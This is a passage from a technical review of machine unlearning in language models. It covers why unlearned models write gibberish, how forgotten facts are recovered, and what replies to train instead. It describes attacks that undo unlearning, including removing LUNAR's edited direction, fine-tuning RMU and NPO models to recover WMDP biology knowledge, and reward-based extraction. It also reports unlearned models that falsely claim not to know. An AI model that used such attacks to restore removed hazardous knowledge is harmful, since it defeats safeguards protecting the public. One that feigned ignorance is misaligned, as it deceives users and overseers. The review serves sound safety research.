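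The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the template was losing probability faster than the name. Training on similarly worded questions restored the template, and the name returned with it. This could also explain some gibberish, because a model that has lost the ordinary words around a fact can't write a normal sentence, even if the link to the fact survives. Yoon and colleagues did not test that explanation directly, but GA penalises common words along with the fact, so damage to ordinary phrasing is to be expected.

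The remedy was to have GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio then stayed close to 1, and after 50 unlearning steps, training on similarly worded data no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the retain set, compared with 0.10 without the rewording.

### The margin account

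*Crossing the Margin Cliff* looks for the cause in where unlearning stops. It measures the gap between the log-probability of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor:

$$m = \log p(y_t) - \log \max_{v \neq y_t} p(v)$$

A positive margin means the model still ranks the correct token highest. In the three-token example of gradient ascent, the margin fell from 2 to −8.8 over ten steps. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* takes the margin at the position in each TOFU answer where the model is least certain, averages these margins across answers, and compares the result with the retrained model's average.

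The paper tested 14 methods, including NPO, RMU and GA with a retain loss, on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model had a higher margin than the retrained one. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model after GA with a retain loss, which had also lost its general abilities. A higher margin doesn't rule out over-forgetting, because the measure covers only one position in each answer and the model may have forgotten too much of the wording elsewhere in the answer.

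Losses such as NPO suppress a token less strongly as it becomes improbable, while the retain loss continues to support wording that the forget and retain sets share. About 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Training settles where the two effects balance, before the margin reaches the retrained model's level, so further training with the same loss would make no difference. This derivation doesn't apply to RMU or GA with a retain loss, because their suppression doesn't weaken in the same way. For these methods, the paper assumes that the retain loss has a similar effect.

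To test relearning, the paper fine-tuned each unlearned 1-billion-parameter model on 20 forget-set examples and scored its answers to other forget-set questions. The average ROUGE score was 0.41. Models with higher margins generally recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.91 at this size and 0.78 for the 8-billion-parameter models.

It is unclear how much of that 0.41 is recovered knowledge. Maini and colleagues' Llama 2 model scored 0.36 before it had learned anything about TOFU's fictional authors, because it wrote fluent guesses. Here, NPO scored 0.35 after the attack and RMU scored 0.47. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but 20 examples could teach an unlearned model TOFU's usual phrasing without recovering any facts beyond those in the examples. A model retrained without the forgotten data and given the same 20 examples would be a better baseline.

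The paper's own method, Margin Calibration, keeps lowering the margin after other losses have weakened. It reduced the average ROUGE after the attack to 0.18, but model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The margin also ended far below the retrained model's, by an average of 30.8. Some of the method's resistance to relearning may therefore come from over-forgetting, since even a model that never learned about the authors should produce enough of the expected phrasing to score above 0.18.

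### When tests overstate recovery

Fluent guesses and newly taught facts can both look like recovered information. Feng and colleagues argue that this problem, along with variation in results between tasks, can make evaluations overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. They also found that many evaluations rely on accidental correlations. They propose that tests should add as little new information to the model as possible, and that researchers should account for the task they use to measure recovery. Their experiments showed that breaking either principle can lead to misleading conclusions.

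The first principle affects some of the studies above more than others. It applies fairly strongly to Hu and colleagues' WMDP test, because GPT wrote the training text as background to some of the benchmark's questions. No model retrained without the forgotten data is available for WMDP, so it is hard to know how much that background helped. Ten examples from the retain set could teach a model much less of the forgotten information. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and Yoon and colleagues' retrained model address the problem directly.

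The amount of information recovered also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences with the forgotten information. An attacker who needs a written explanation would therefore recover much less than the multiple-choice score suggests.

An informal 2026 experiment found a similar gap. The experimenter fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. These are the results for four of the unlearned versions.

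| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1%, 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8%, 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| GA with a retain loss | 26.4%, 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| Trained towards "I don't know" | 35.2%, 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |

Maths problems can't have taught the RMU model hundreds of facts about biology. The result for GA with a retain loss is harder to interpret, because that model had fallen to chance on MMLU too, and both scores rose together. The model may have regained general abilities that help with biology questions, along with whatever hazardous knowledge it had kept.

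The experimenter also read some of the replies after removing the directions that unlearning had added to the activations. For questions whose answers had changed, only 40% of the RMU model's replies gave reasoning that supported the correct choice, compared with 47% for a variant of RMU. In the other replies, the text didn't support the chosen option, contradicted it or made no sense.

The remaining answers may not all have been lucky guesses. Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly throughout, only 60% to 63% of replies gave reasoning that supported the answer. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects general damage to the models' writing. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the work has not been formally reviewed.

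The NPO model shows most clearly that a model can regain accuracy without regaining the ability to write coherently. Removing a direction raised its accuracy on biology questions from 26.6% to 56.4%, but it still wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. Someone could therefore use it to choose between answers they already had, but not to get an explanation of one.

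## How reliable is gibberish as a sign of recoverable information?

Gibberish is evidence of recoverable information only if models that still have the information produce gibberish more often than models that have lost it. In the same way, a symptom helps a doctor diagnose a disease only if it is more common among people who have the disease than among people who don't.

### A worked example

Let R mean that someone could recover the forgotten information from an unlearned model, and G that the model writes gibberish about it. Bayes' rule gives the odds of R after a tester sees G:

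$$\frac{P(R|G)}{P(\text{not }R|G)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)} \times \frac{P(G|R)}{P(G|\text{not }R)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, gibberish is no evidence either way, and if it is below 1, gibberish is evidence that the information is gone.

As a made-up example, suppose the information is recoverable from 950 of 1,000 unlearned models. Suppose also that 60% of those 950 write gibberish about the forgotten topic, compared with 30% of the other 50.

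| Models | Recoverable | Not recoverable | Share recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Those that write gibberish | 570 | 15 | 97.4% |
| Those that reply fluently | 380 | 35 | 91.6% |

Gibberish has a likelihood ratio of 2, but it raises the probability that the information is recoverable only from 95.0% to 97.4%, because that probability was already so high. Even after a fluent reply, the information is probably still there. If only half of the models had recoverable information, gibberish with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 50% to 66.7%, and a fluent reply would lower it to 36.4%.

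The probability that the information is recoverable, before seeing any gibberish, depends on what the attacker can do. It is probably high if the attacker can fine-tune the model. Deeb and Roger recovered held-out facts after all three methods they tested. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found only one case in which a model seemed to have lost the target information permanently without wider damage. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) acknowledges that two methods related to RMU may not truly erase knowledge, and that attacks can recover it. The probability is lower if the attacker can only ask questions, so gibberish can change it more.

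The likelihood ratio also depends on which models count as having lost the information. Retrained models almost never write gibberish, so including them would make the ratio look very high, but mostly because gibberish distinguishes unlearned models from retrained ones. A tester who already knows that a model went through unlearning needs to compare it with other unlearned models.

### The same behaviour with different recovery speeds

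Nobody seems to have measured both rates across a large collection of unlearned models, so the evidence comes from smaller comparisons. In one, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made models forget either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained a randomly initialized model to imitate each unlearned one.

The new model behaved like the unlearned model but relearned the missing ability much more slowly. A likely reason is that it copied the unlearned model's outputs without inheriting the weights that still stored the ability. A tester who only read the replies would have little basis for telling the two apart. The experiment shows that models with similar replies can differ greatly in how easily someone can reverse the unlearning. However, it tested broad abilities, not individual facts, and slower relearning doesn't prove that nothing remained.

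### Coherence and recovery in the same models

Tang and Khanna (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, measuring both gibberish and recovery as they gradually strengthened one part of an unlearning method.

Their method adds a term to an existing unlearning objective to separate the model's activations on forget-set text from those on retain-set text. For each forget-set example, it averages the final-layer activations over all the tokens to get a vector z. It does the same for a version with the question reworded, which gives z⁺, and for 32 retain-set examples, which give the vectors z⁻. The extra loss for one example is

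$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\log \frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{32} e^{s(z,z_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here s is cosine similarity, and τ controls how much weight the most similar retain examples get. The loss is low when the vectors for the two versions of the forget-set example are similar to each other and different from those of the retain examples. The runs described here also apply the loss with the forget and retain sets swapped. A coefficient λ sets this term's weight in the full objective.

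The base method was SimNPO, the simpler variant of NPO, which Tang and Khanna used to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 20 TOFU authors. For each value of λ, they scored the replies to all 400 forget-set questions with a gibberish classifier. They then fine-tuned the model on 40 of those questions for 64 steps and tracked the probability of the forgotten answers:

$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{before}} - p_0}$$

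The probability is $p_{\text{before}}$ before unlearning, $p_0$ just after it, and $p_t$ after $t$ steps of further training. Full recovery gives $y_t = 1$. The recovery score is the area under the curve of $y_t$, measured at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, so a higher score means faster recovery.

| λ | Text cleanness | Share taken by the most common four-token sequence | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
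| 0 (SimNPO alone) | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0.310 |
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0.251 |

More gibberish doesn't consistently mean faster recovery. As λ rises from 0.3 to 2, the replies become much more repetitive and recovery gets slightly faster, which fits the idea that gibberish is a sign of recoverable information. But the model trained with SimNPO alone recovered fastest, and its replies were among the cleanest. Across all five models, the correlation between cleanness and recovery is only about 0.06.

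The small rise in recovery from 0.212 to 0.251 may also be partly chance, because each row describes a single training run. When Tang and Khanna repeated the λ = 1 run with different random seeds, its recovery score ranged from 0.218 to 0.241. The contrast with SimNPO alone is firmer, because the λ = 1 model recovered more slowly in all three seeds, even though it wrote far more gibberish in the run where they measured both.

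The gibberish at λ = 1 also seems confined to the forgotten topic. Tang and Khanna compared this model with SimNPO alone on 13 measures of general ability, such as maths, coding and following instructions. On the 11 measures with standard errors, no difference exceeded 1.2 standard errors. MMLU accuracy was 59.3%, against 59.0% for SimNPO alone. So a model with gibberish on just one topic can be harder to restore than a more fluent model that has forgotten the same authors.

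Results from one method on one benchmark can disprove the claim that more gibberish always means easier recovery, but they can't give a likelihood ratio. Tang and Khanna report that the recovery curves with and without their extra term converge within 64 steps. The score therefore measures how fast the answers return more than whether they return, and possibly none of the models compared had lost the information. Changing λ rearranges the model's activations, which could affect recovery whether or not the model writes gibberish. Some of the gain may also be new learning rather than recovery, because the 40 training questions are among the 400 used for scoring.

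The choice of unlearning method made a bigger difference than λ. Without the extra term, GA with a retain loss scored 0.383 for recovery and NPO scored 0.068. NPO's score may be low partly because the model still retained some of the answers, which left less to recover. In the main results for the same model size, the forgotten answers had a probability of 0.36 after NPO, compared with 0.12 after SimNPO.

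### Fluent refusals that hide the answer

Some models leak forgotten information without ever writing gibberish. For example, Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the hazardous knowledge from a model trained to refuse. LUNAR is a clearer test because it edits so little of the model. It is one of the methods that Au and colleagues attacked using only questions.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, wanted to avoid both gibberish and invented answers. Their method steers the model's activations on forget-set questions towards those that accompany a refusal. The developer first collects reference prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gives an *unlearning vector*, which the method adds to each forget-set activation to set its target:

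$$r = \bar a_{\text{ref}} - \bar a_{\text{forget}}, \qquad a'(x) = a(x) + r$$

Training then adjusts a single matrix, the last part of an MLP block in one middle layer, to produce a′(x) on forget-set text and the original activations on retain-set text. The other weights stay the same. When Shen and colleagues chose the layer by how likely replies were to start with "I", as a sign of refusal, some models wrote "I" over and over, so they compared the meaning of whole replies with suitable refusals instead.

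The main tests used PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts. When asked for the date of a contract between two made-up companies, the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date, while the retrained model gave a wrong one.

LUNAR's target differs from RMU's in a way that matters for recovery. RMU steers every forget-set token towards the same vector, which removes the differences between questions at that layer. LUNAR adds the same vector to each activation, so the differences remain:

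$$a'(x_1) - a'(x_2) = a(x_1) - a(x_2)$$

If training reached these targets exactly, subtracting r would restore the original activations, and the unchanged later layers could produce the old answers again.

Shen and colleagues tried this subtraction and reported that it failed. After the attack, the word overlap between the replies and the forgotten answers was 0.000 for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, though it rose from 0.012 to 0.160 for Qwen2-7B. Shen and colleagues suggest that training never quite reaches the target, and that even a small error can turn a precise fact into a wrong one. On Llama-2-7B, skipping the edited layers raised the overlap from 0.007 to 0.117, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 0.167. They attribute the increase from skipping layers mainly to shared words and lucky guesses on two-choice questions.

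A single author's informal 2026 red-teaming experiment on Llama-2-7B reached a different conclusion. The author compared the original and unlearned weights and found that LUNAR had changed only one matrix, almost entirely along one direction. Removing that direction restored the correct answer to every forgotten question, so the answers were still available. This is not surprising, since the other weights were unchanged.

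The author then repeated the attack without the original weights, comparing the average activations on refused and answered prompts at each of the model's 32 layers. The difference was largest at layer 22, the one LUNAR had edited. Partly removing the direction of this difference restored correct answers to about 45% of the forgotten questions.

Removing less of the direction produced realistic but wrong answers, while removing more produced gibberish. The stored weights were the same each time, so changing this setting alone turned a correct answer into a wrong one or gibberish. A tester who saw only the wrong answers or only the gibberish could easily misjudge what the model had kept.

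Another experiment used reinforcement learning, with a reward for replies whose wording overlapped with the true answer. After five passes, the share of questions answered correctly on the first try rose from 5% to 60%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge because the model can learn from the reward which guesses are right.

These results don't directly contradict Shen and colleagues' robustness tests, which used a version of LUNAR that edits three layers of Llama-2-7B. The informal experiment edited only one layer, and its author suggests that edits to several layers might be harder to undo. It also used only invented contracts, and real knowledge may be spread more widely through the weights.

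### Gibberish on every prompt

Gibberish is least informative when a model produces it in response to every prompt. *BLADE* reports that Llama-2-7B collapsed when gradient ascent (GA) with a retain loss was used to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The model scored 0.000 on questions about the books and 0.004 on the material it was supposed to retain.

Such a model would write nonsense about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father whether it had kept, lost or never learned the information about his profession. Both rates in the likelihood ratio are then 100%, so the ratio is 1.

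The collapsed model may still have the information. Xu, Yue and colleagues call a collapse *reversible* if brief further training nearly restores performance on the forget set. They tested Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B on up to 100 deletion requests in a row. Some collapsed models recovered fully after further training, while others stayed collapsed, depending on the unlearning method, the learning rate and the number of requests.

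Attacks that change the weights little or not at all didn't distinguish reversible from irreversible collapse. Even when the collapse was reversible, jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, lower numerical precision and five worked examples in the prompt all failed to restore the information. Further training restored it, but some of that training used the forget set, so the models could have learned the answers again. Training on the retain set or unrelated data mostly avoids this problem, but it restored the information more slowly.

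### What to check after seeing gibberish

A tester should first find out whether the gibberish is confined to the forgotten topic. This takes open-ended questions about the forgotten material, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones, because a multiple-choice score can look normal even when the model can no longer write a sentence. Harmless questions that merely mention the topic also help. If the gibberish is confined to the topic, that shows the model can still detect the topic, but not that the forgotten information can be recovered.

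The tester can next compare the gibberish with the retrained model's output. If the retrained model makes a fluent guess, as it usually does on TOFU, gibberish is a sign of over-forgetting and may reveal that unlearning took place. For hazardous knowledge, where no retrained model exists, the tester can ask the original model about invented people or technical subjects it can't have encountered. Its replies are only a rough substitute, but they show how the model writes when it has no answer.

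Neither check shows whether someone could recover the information. To test that, the tester can use Deeb and Roger's method of training the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. If a model retrained without the forgotten data exists, it should get the same training, to avoid mistaking newly taught information for recovered information, a risk Feng and colleagues warn about.

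Suppose the tester holds back 100 independent facts and asks a four-choice question about each. A model that had lost the facts would get about 25 right by guessing, with a standard deviation of 4.3. It would almost never score 60, which is eight standard deviations higher. The likelihood ratio for such a score is therefore very large, while the ratio for gibberish may be close to 1.

Holding some of the forgotten facts out of the fine-tuning data matters even when the unlearning has resisted other attacks. *BLADE*'s method held up well against reworded questions, jailbreaks and optimised prompts, but did worse when the attacker fine-tuned the model on the original forget data. Because that data contains the answers, the result doesn't show how much the model had kept. If the held-out facts don't return, the tester should try other learning rates, more training steps and different training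 data before concluding that they are gone.

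## What should an unlearned model say instead?

A developer who wants to avoid gibberish has to decide what the model should write instead. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "I don't know" about everything it has forgotten or behave like the retrained model, which may invent facts. The choice affects how useful and truthful the replies are and what an observer can learn from them. None of these replies shows whether the information is gone, because a model can give any of them with the old answer still in its weights.

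### Plausible substitute answers

AltPO, Mekala and colleagues' method, trains the model to give other answers that fit the question. The developer first has the model rewrite each forget-set answer with different facts, so that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father might become an actor. Training then uses DPO, with the invented answer $y_a$ as the preferred reply and the true answer $y_f$ as the rejected one:

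$$\mathcal{L}_{AltPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_f}{r_a}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right] + w_r\,\ell_r$$

As in NPO, the ratio $r_f$ is the true answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and $r_a$ is the corresponding ratio for the invented answer. The ordinary retain loss is $\ell_r$, and $w_r$ is its weight. The loss falls when the invented answer becomes more probable or the true one less probable. If $r_a$ stayed at 1, the first term would be the NPO loss.

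AltPO needs both the invented answers and the true ones, since training only on invented answers failed TOFU's test of forgetting. Mekala and colleagues also tried combining ordinary training on the invented answers with plain gradient ascent on the true ones. That version passed the test, but only 49% of its forget-set replies were sensible, compared with 88% for AltPO in the same comparison.

A model trained on a single invented answer tends to memorise it and repeat it with confidence (the probability the model gives to its own replies). Mekala and colleagues therefore sample several invented answers for each question, which spreads the probability over alternatives, such as different professions. They measured the effect on Llama 2 with 20 authors to forget.

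| Invented answers per question | Forget quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The retrained model's confidence was 0.89. Using more invented answers makes the unlearned model less confident in its falsehoods, but it also moves that confidence further from the retrained model's, which an observer who can see the probabilities might notice. Mekala and colleagues chose to use five.

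The invented answers can come from a model other than the one being unlearned. A copy of Llama 2 that had never been trained on the authors produced equally good ones, with a forget quality of 0.71 and 94% sensible replies. Using such a model is safer, because a model trained on the true answer may include part of it in the invented one.

The main drawback of AltPO is that the model states falsehoods in normal prose. Even with five alternatives, its average confidence is 0.78, so a reader gets little warning that an answer is false. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out low-confidence replies, but that would miss the confident errors.

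The main AltPO experiments did not try to extract the forgotten answers. Gupta and colleagues later did, and their automated prompts worked about as well against AltPO as against the other methods.

### Training the model to admit ignorance

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, object to using the retrained model as the standard. When a retrained TOFU model answered questions about authors it had never seen, GPT-4o classified 74% of the replies as hallucinations. If the authors were real, readers might believe and repeat the errors, and the authors might have to reveal the true facts to correct them. Someone who had requested deletion also couldn't tell whether a partly correct answer came from poor unlearning or a guess. Yuan and colleagues recommend that an unlearned model either avoid the subject or say it doesn't know.

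The simplest way to do this is to fine-tune the model to answer each forget-set question with one of 100 stock replies such as "I don't know". The difficulty is that questions about other people look much the same, so the model begins to refuse those too. An ordinary retain loss raises the probability of the right answer to a retain-set question, but does not directly penalise the refusal. Yuan and colleagues replace it with an *answer preservation* (AP) loss that compares the two:

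$$\mathcal{L}_{AP} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_\theta(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

In this formula x is a retain-set question, y is its correct answer and y′ is a stock refusal. The gradient raises the probability of y and lowers that of y′, with a weight of

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(p_\theta(y|x)/p_\theta(y'|x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

If β is 0.1, the weight is only 0.007 when the correct answer is e⁵⁰ times as probable as the refusal, and it rises to 0.5 if the two become equally probable. The loss therefore has little effect until the model starts refusing questions it should answer. Yuan and colleagues call the combined method IDK+AP.

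Its counterpart, ME+GD, specifies no reply at all. It makes the model as uncertain as possible about every token of the forget-set questions and answers, by moving its output distribution $P_t$ towards a uniform distribution U over the K tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ME} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log K - H(P_t)\right)\right]$$

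T is the number of tokens and H is entropy. ME stands for maximum entropy, and GD for the accompanying gradient descent on the retain set. The target imitates a randomly initialised model, which contains no information about the forget set. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss can't fall below 0. But a model that reached the target exactly would pick every token at random, so ME+GD deliberately trains the model towards gibberish.

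Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on 20 real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew well. *Utility* in the table combines six scores on questions about other people. *Forget efficacy* is 1 minus the average of five scores for how closely the model still matches the old answers. TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, is one of the five general tests in the last column.

| Method | Utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | Average of general tests |
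|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1% | 56.6% |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| Stock refusals, ordinary retain loss | 0.00 | 0.82 | 24.8% | 49.3% |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6% | 49.9% |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 48.5% | 52.9% |

The AP loss fixed most of the damage to the model's answers about other people without weakening forgetting. It helped less on TriviaQA, where accuracy still fell by more than 17 points. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA's short questions look too much like the forget set.

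IDK+AP also depends on having enough retain data. When the researchers made a model forget 90% of TOFU's authors in nine rounds, its utility fell almost to zero, mainly because it lost general knowledge. Adding unrelated instruction data to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this.

ME+GD has the best balance in the table, but forget efficacy doesn't measure whether its replies are readable. A meaningless reply counts as excellent forgetting because it has little in common with the old answer. Yuan and colleagues measure repetitive output with a score called token entropy, but they leave it out of their forget-set evaluation. Their main experiments did not test whether the forgotten information could be recovered after either method.

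### Whether "I don't know" is true

An unlearned model that says "I don't know" may in fact know the answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) measures whether unlearned models are honest about this. On the forget set, it counts a model as dishonest if it confidently reproduces the old knowledge, invents a substitute, or declines to answer once but then answers when someone rephrases the question. By this definition, AltPO's fluent made-up answers are failures even when they match the retrained model's.

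In the main tests, the experimenters gave versions of Zephyr-7B about 1,200 open-ended biology questions from WMDP. Whenever a model declined to answer, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, and told it to answer only yes or no. The table gives the share of all questions that each model declined at first and the share on which it then also confirmed that it didn't know.

| Model | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
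|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then trained on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

After unlearning with RMU or ME+GD, the model is barely more likely to admit ignorance than it was before. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description. Training on refusals makes the model admit ignorance much more often, but it abandons more than half of those refusals after one mild follow-up question. The follow-up is a crude test, because a model that tends to answer "yes" to anything would look consistent.

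IDK+AP produced the clearest mismatch between a model's replies and the knowledge it retains. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it raised the share of declined questions from 5.9% to 15.0%, but accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%, so the model retained nearly all of the knowledge tested. However, some of the stock replies in this experiment stated that the model could not provide information about biological weapons. The charge of dishonesty applies only to the replies that claim ignorance, because a refusal to provide information describes a policy and is not a lie if the model has the knowledge.

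Multiple-choice tests can also make a model seem to recognize what it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* added "I don't know" as option E, and an NPO version of the 8-billion-parameter model chose it 71.0% of the time. The model chose option E 71.1% of the time when the text was changed to "I like the weather in California". In another test, which put the added option in a random position, an NPO model picked "I don't know" in 19% of cases and the irrelevant sentence in 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. NPO had taught the models to avoid the letters A to D, regardless of what option E said.

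*ReVa*, the paper's own method, changes the target that RMU uses. The experimenters asked an RMU model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular stranger's brain contains, and averaged its activations just before each reply. This gives a direction r for each layer that is meant to represent not knowing. A second round of training then moves forget-set activations towards c·r, where RMU used c·u with a random u:

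$$\mathcal{L}_{ReVa} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t \in x}\left\|M_\theta(t) - c\,r\right\|_2^2\right]$$

L(x) is the number of tokens in the text. The best results came from layer 18 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. Biology accuracy was 30.6%, MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.6%, and training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP. But over five rounds of rephrased questions, the share that the model declined to answer fell from 64.0% to 25.5%.

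ReVa does not remove knowledge by itself. Applied to the original Zephyr-7B without RMU, it left biology accuracy at 64.7%, and the model declined only 2.4% of questions. The model's claim of ignorance is therefore true only to the extent that RMU removed the knowledge, and Łucki and colleagues largely reversed RMU with ten harmless training examples. *Unlearners Can Lie* acknowledges that it did not study relearning extensively. ReVa's "I don't know" accurately describes what the model can answer when asked, but the answer may well remain in the weights.

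### Removing only the facts

A developer can also try to leave the model's sentences alone and take out only the words that carry the information. *Token-selective* losses do this by giving each token $y_t$ of a forget-set answer its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_f(y_t)$$

In "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", an ideal weighting would be 1 for "civil engineer" and 0 for everything else. The model would still write "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a" and then complete the sentence with whichever profession was now most likely.

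Koh and colleagues use a loss of this kind, and so does *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*. Such methods differ mainly in how they find the important tokens. Mekala and colleagues describe two older methods that replace "anchor" words with alternatives. In one, GPT-4 picks the anchors, while the other treats every noun as an anchor.

If the selection works, the model outputs a fluent wrong answer instead of gibberish, with the same risk of falsehood as AltPO. The developer doesn't have to write the substitute answers, but also doesn't control what they are. The most likely alternative may be a paraphrase of the fact, as when Li, Wang and colleagues' model still generated the claim that Hsiao writes in English.

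There is some reason to expect these losses to make recovery harder. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, forgotten names came back once further training had restored the template around them. A loss that spared the template would have to lower the probability of the name directly. Checking this prediction would take a relearning test with a retrained model as a control. *Learning What to Forget* reports a better balance between forgetting and retention, but that doesn't show that recovery is harder, because a model can score well on both while the fact is still recoverable.

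*Attention smoothing*, a 2026 approach, tries to spare grammar without choosing tokens. Attention is the step by which each token gathers information from earlier ones. The model gives each earlier token a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

Here T is a temperature, normally 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 then give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 4. Recalling a father's profession probably requires strong attention to one name, while choosing "is" or "a" depends on cues spread across the sentence. Training the model to behave on forget-set text as if its attention were flatter should therefore impair its recall of the fact more than its grammar.

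But weaker attention changes how the model retrieves a fact, and the fact itself may still be stored in the model. Fluent sentences after this treatment would not be evidence that the fact was removed unless a separate attempt to recover it had failed.

### Steering towards a meaningful concept

RMU produces nonsense because it steers activations towards a direction that doesn't represent anything the later layers can use. LUNAR instead steers them towards activations that accompany a refusal. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) extends this to any concept that a single direction in the activations can represent, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment.

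To find the direction, the experimenters collect prompts that do and don't express the concept, and train a simple linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept vector $\lambda_W$. *Representational addition* then trains the model to add this vector to its original activations on forget-set text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - \left(h_0(x) + c\,\lambda_W\right)\right\|_2^2$$

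As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. The table compares a truthfulness vector with a random one. WMDP accuracy covers biology and cybersecurity, and the last column shows accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option.

| Model | Vector added | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% |
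| Zephyr-7B | Random | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Truthfulness | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 55.7% | 59.6% | 28.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.5% | 53.6% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | 25.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

A meaningful direction suppresses WMDP answers about as well as noise does, but it reduces general knowledge slightly more. MMLU accuracy falls by 3.5 points for Zephyr and 6.6 for Mistral compared with the untouched models.

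TruthfulQA has nothing to do with the forget set, so the rise in its scores means that the steering has spread to prompts on which the model should behave as before. The same spread can make answers worse. With a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment, Zephyr correctly labelled only 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%, and called 44.9% of them positive. *Beyond Forgetting* presents such effects as controllable and warns that someone could misuse them. For a developer who wants to leave other behaviour unchanged, they are damage that the retain loss failed to prevent.

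TruthfulQA scores also don't show how the model answers hazardous questions, the ones on which a random vector causes gibberish. The target adds the same vector to every original activation, as LUNAR's does, so subtracting that vector might bring the old answers back. The experimenters designed the method to test their hypothesis about concepts, not to resist attacks.

### The defence of gibberish

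*BLADE* (2026) defends incoherent replies as the safer outcome. Its forget loss is a version of maximum entropy that stops once the model is uncertain enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;\tau\log V - H(p_t)\right)$$

V is the vocabulary size, N is the number of tokens and τ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss for a token reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as it would be choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens. Ordinary sentences rarely have that much uncertainty at every word, so a model trained this way will probably write nonsense. The model produced fragments of words when asked for the gender of one forgotten TOFU author, but its published replies to retain-set questions were coherent and correct.

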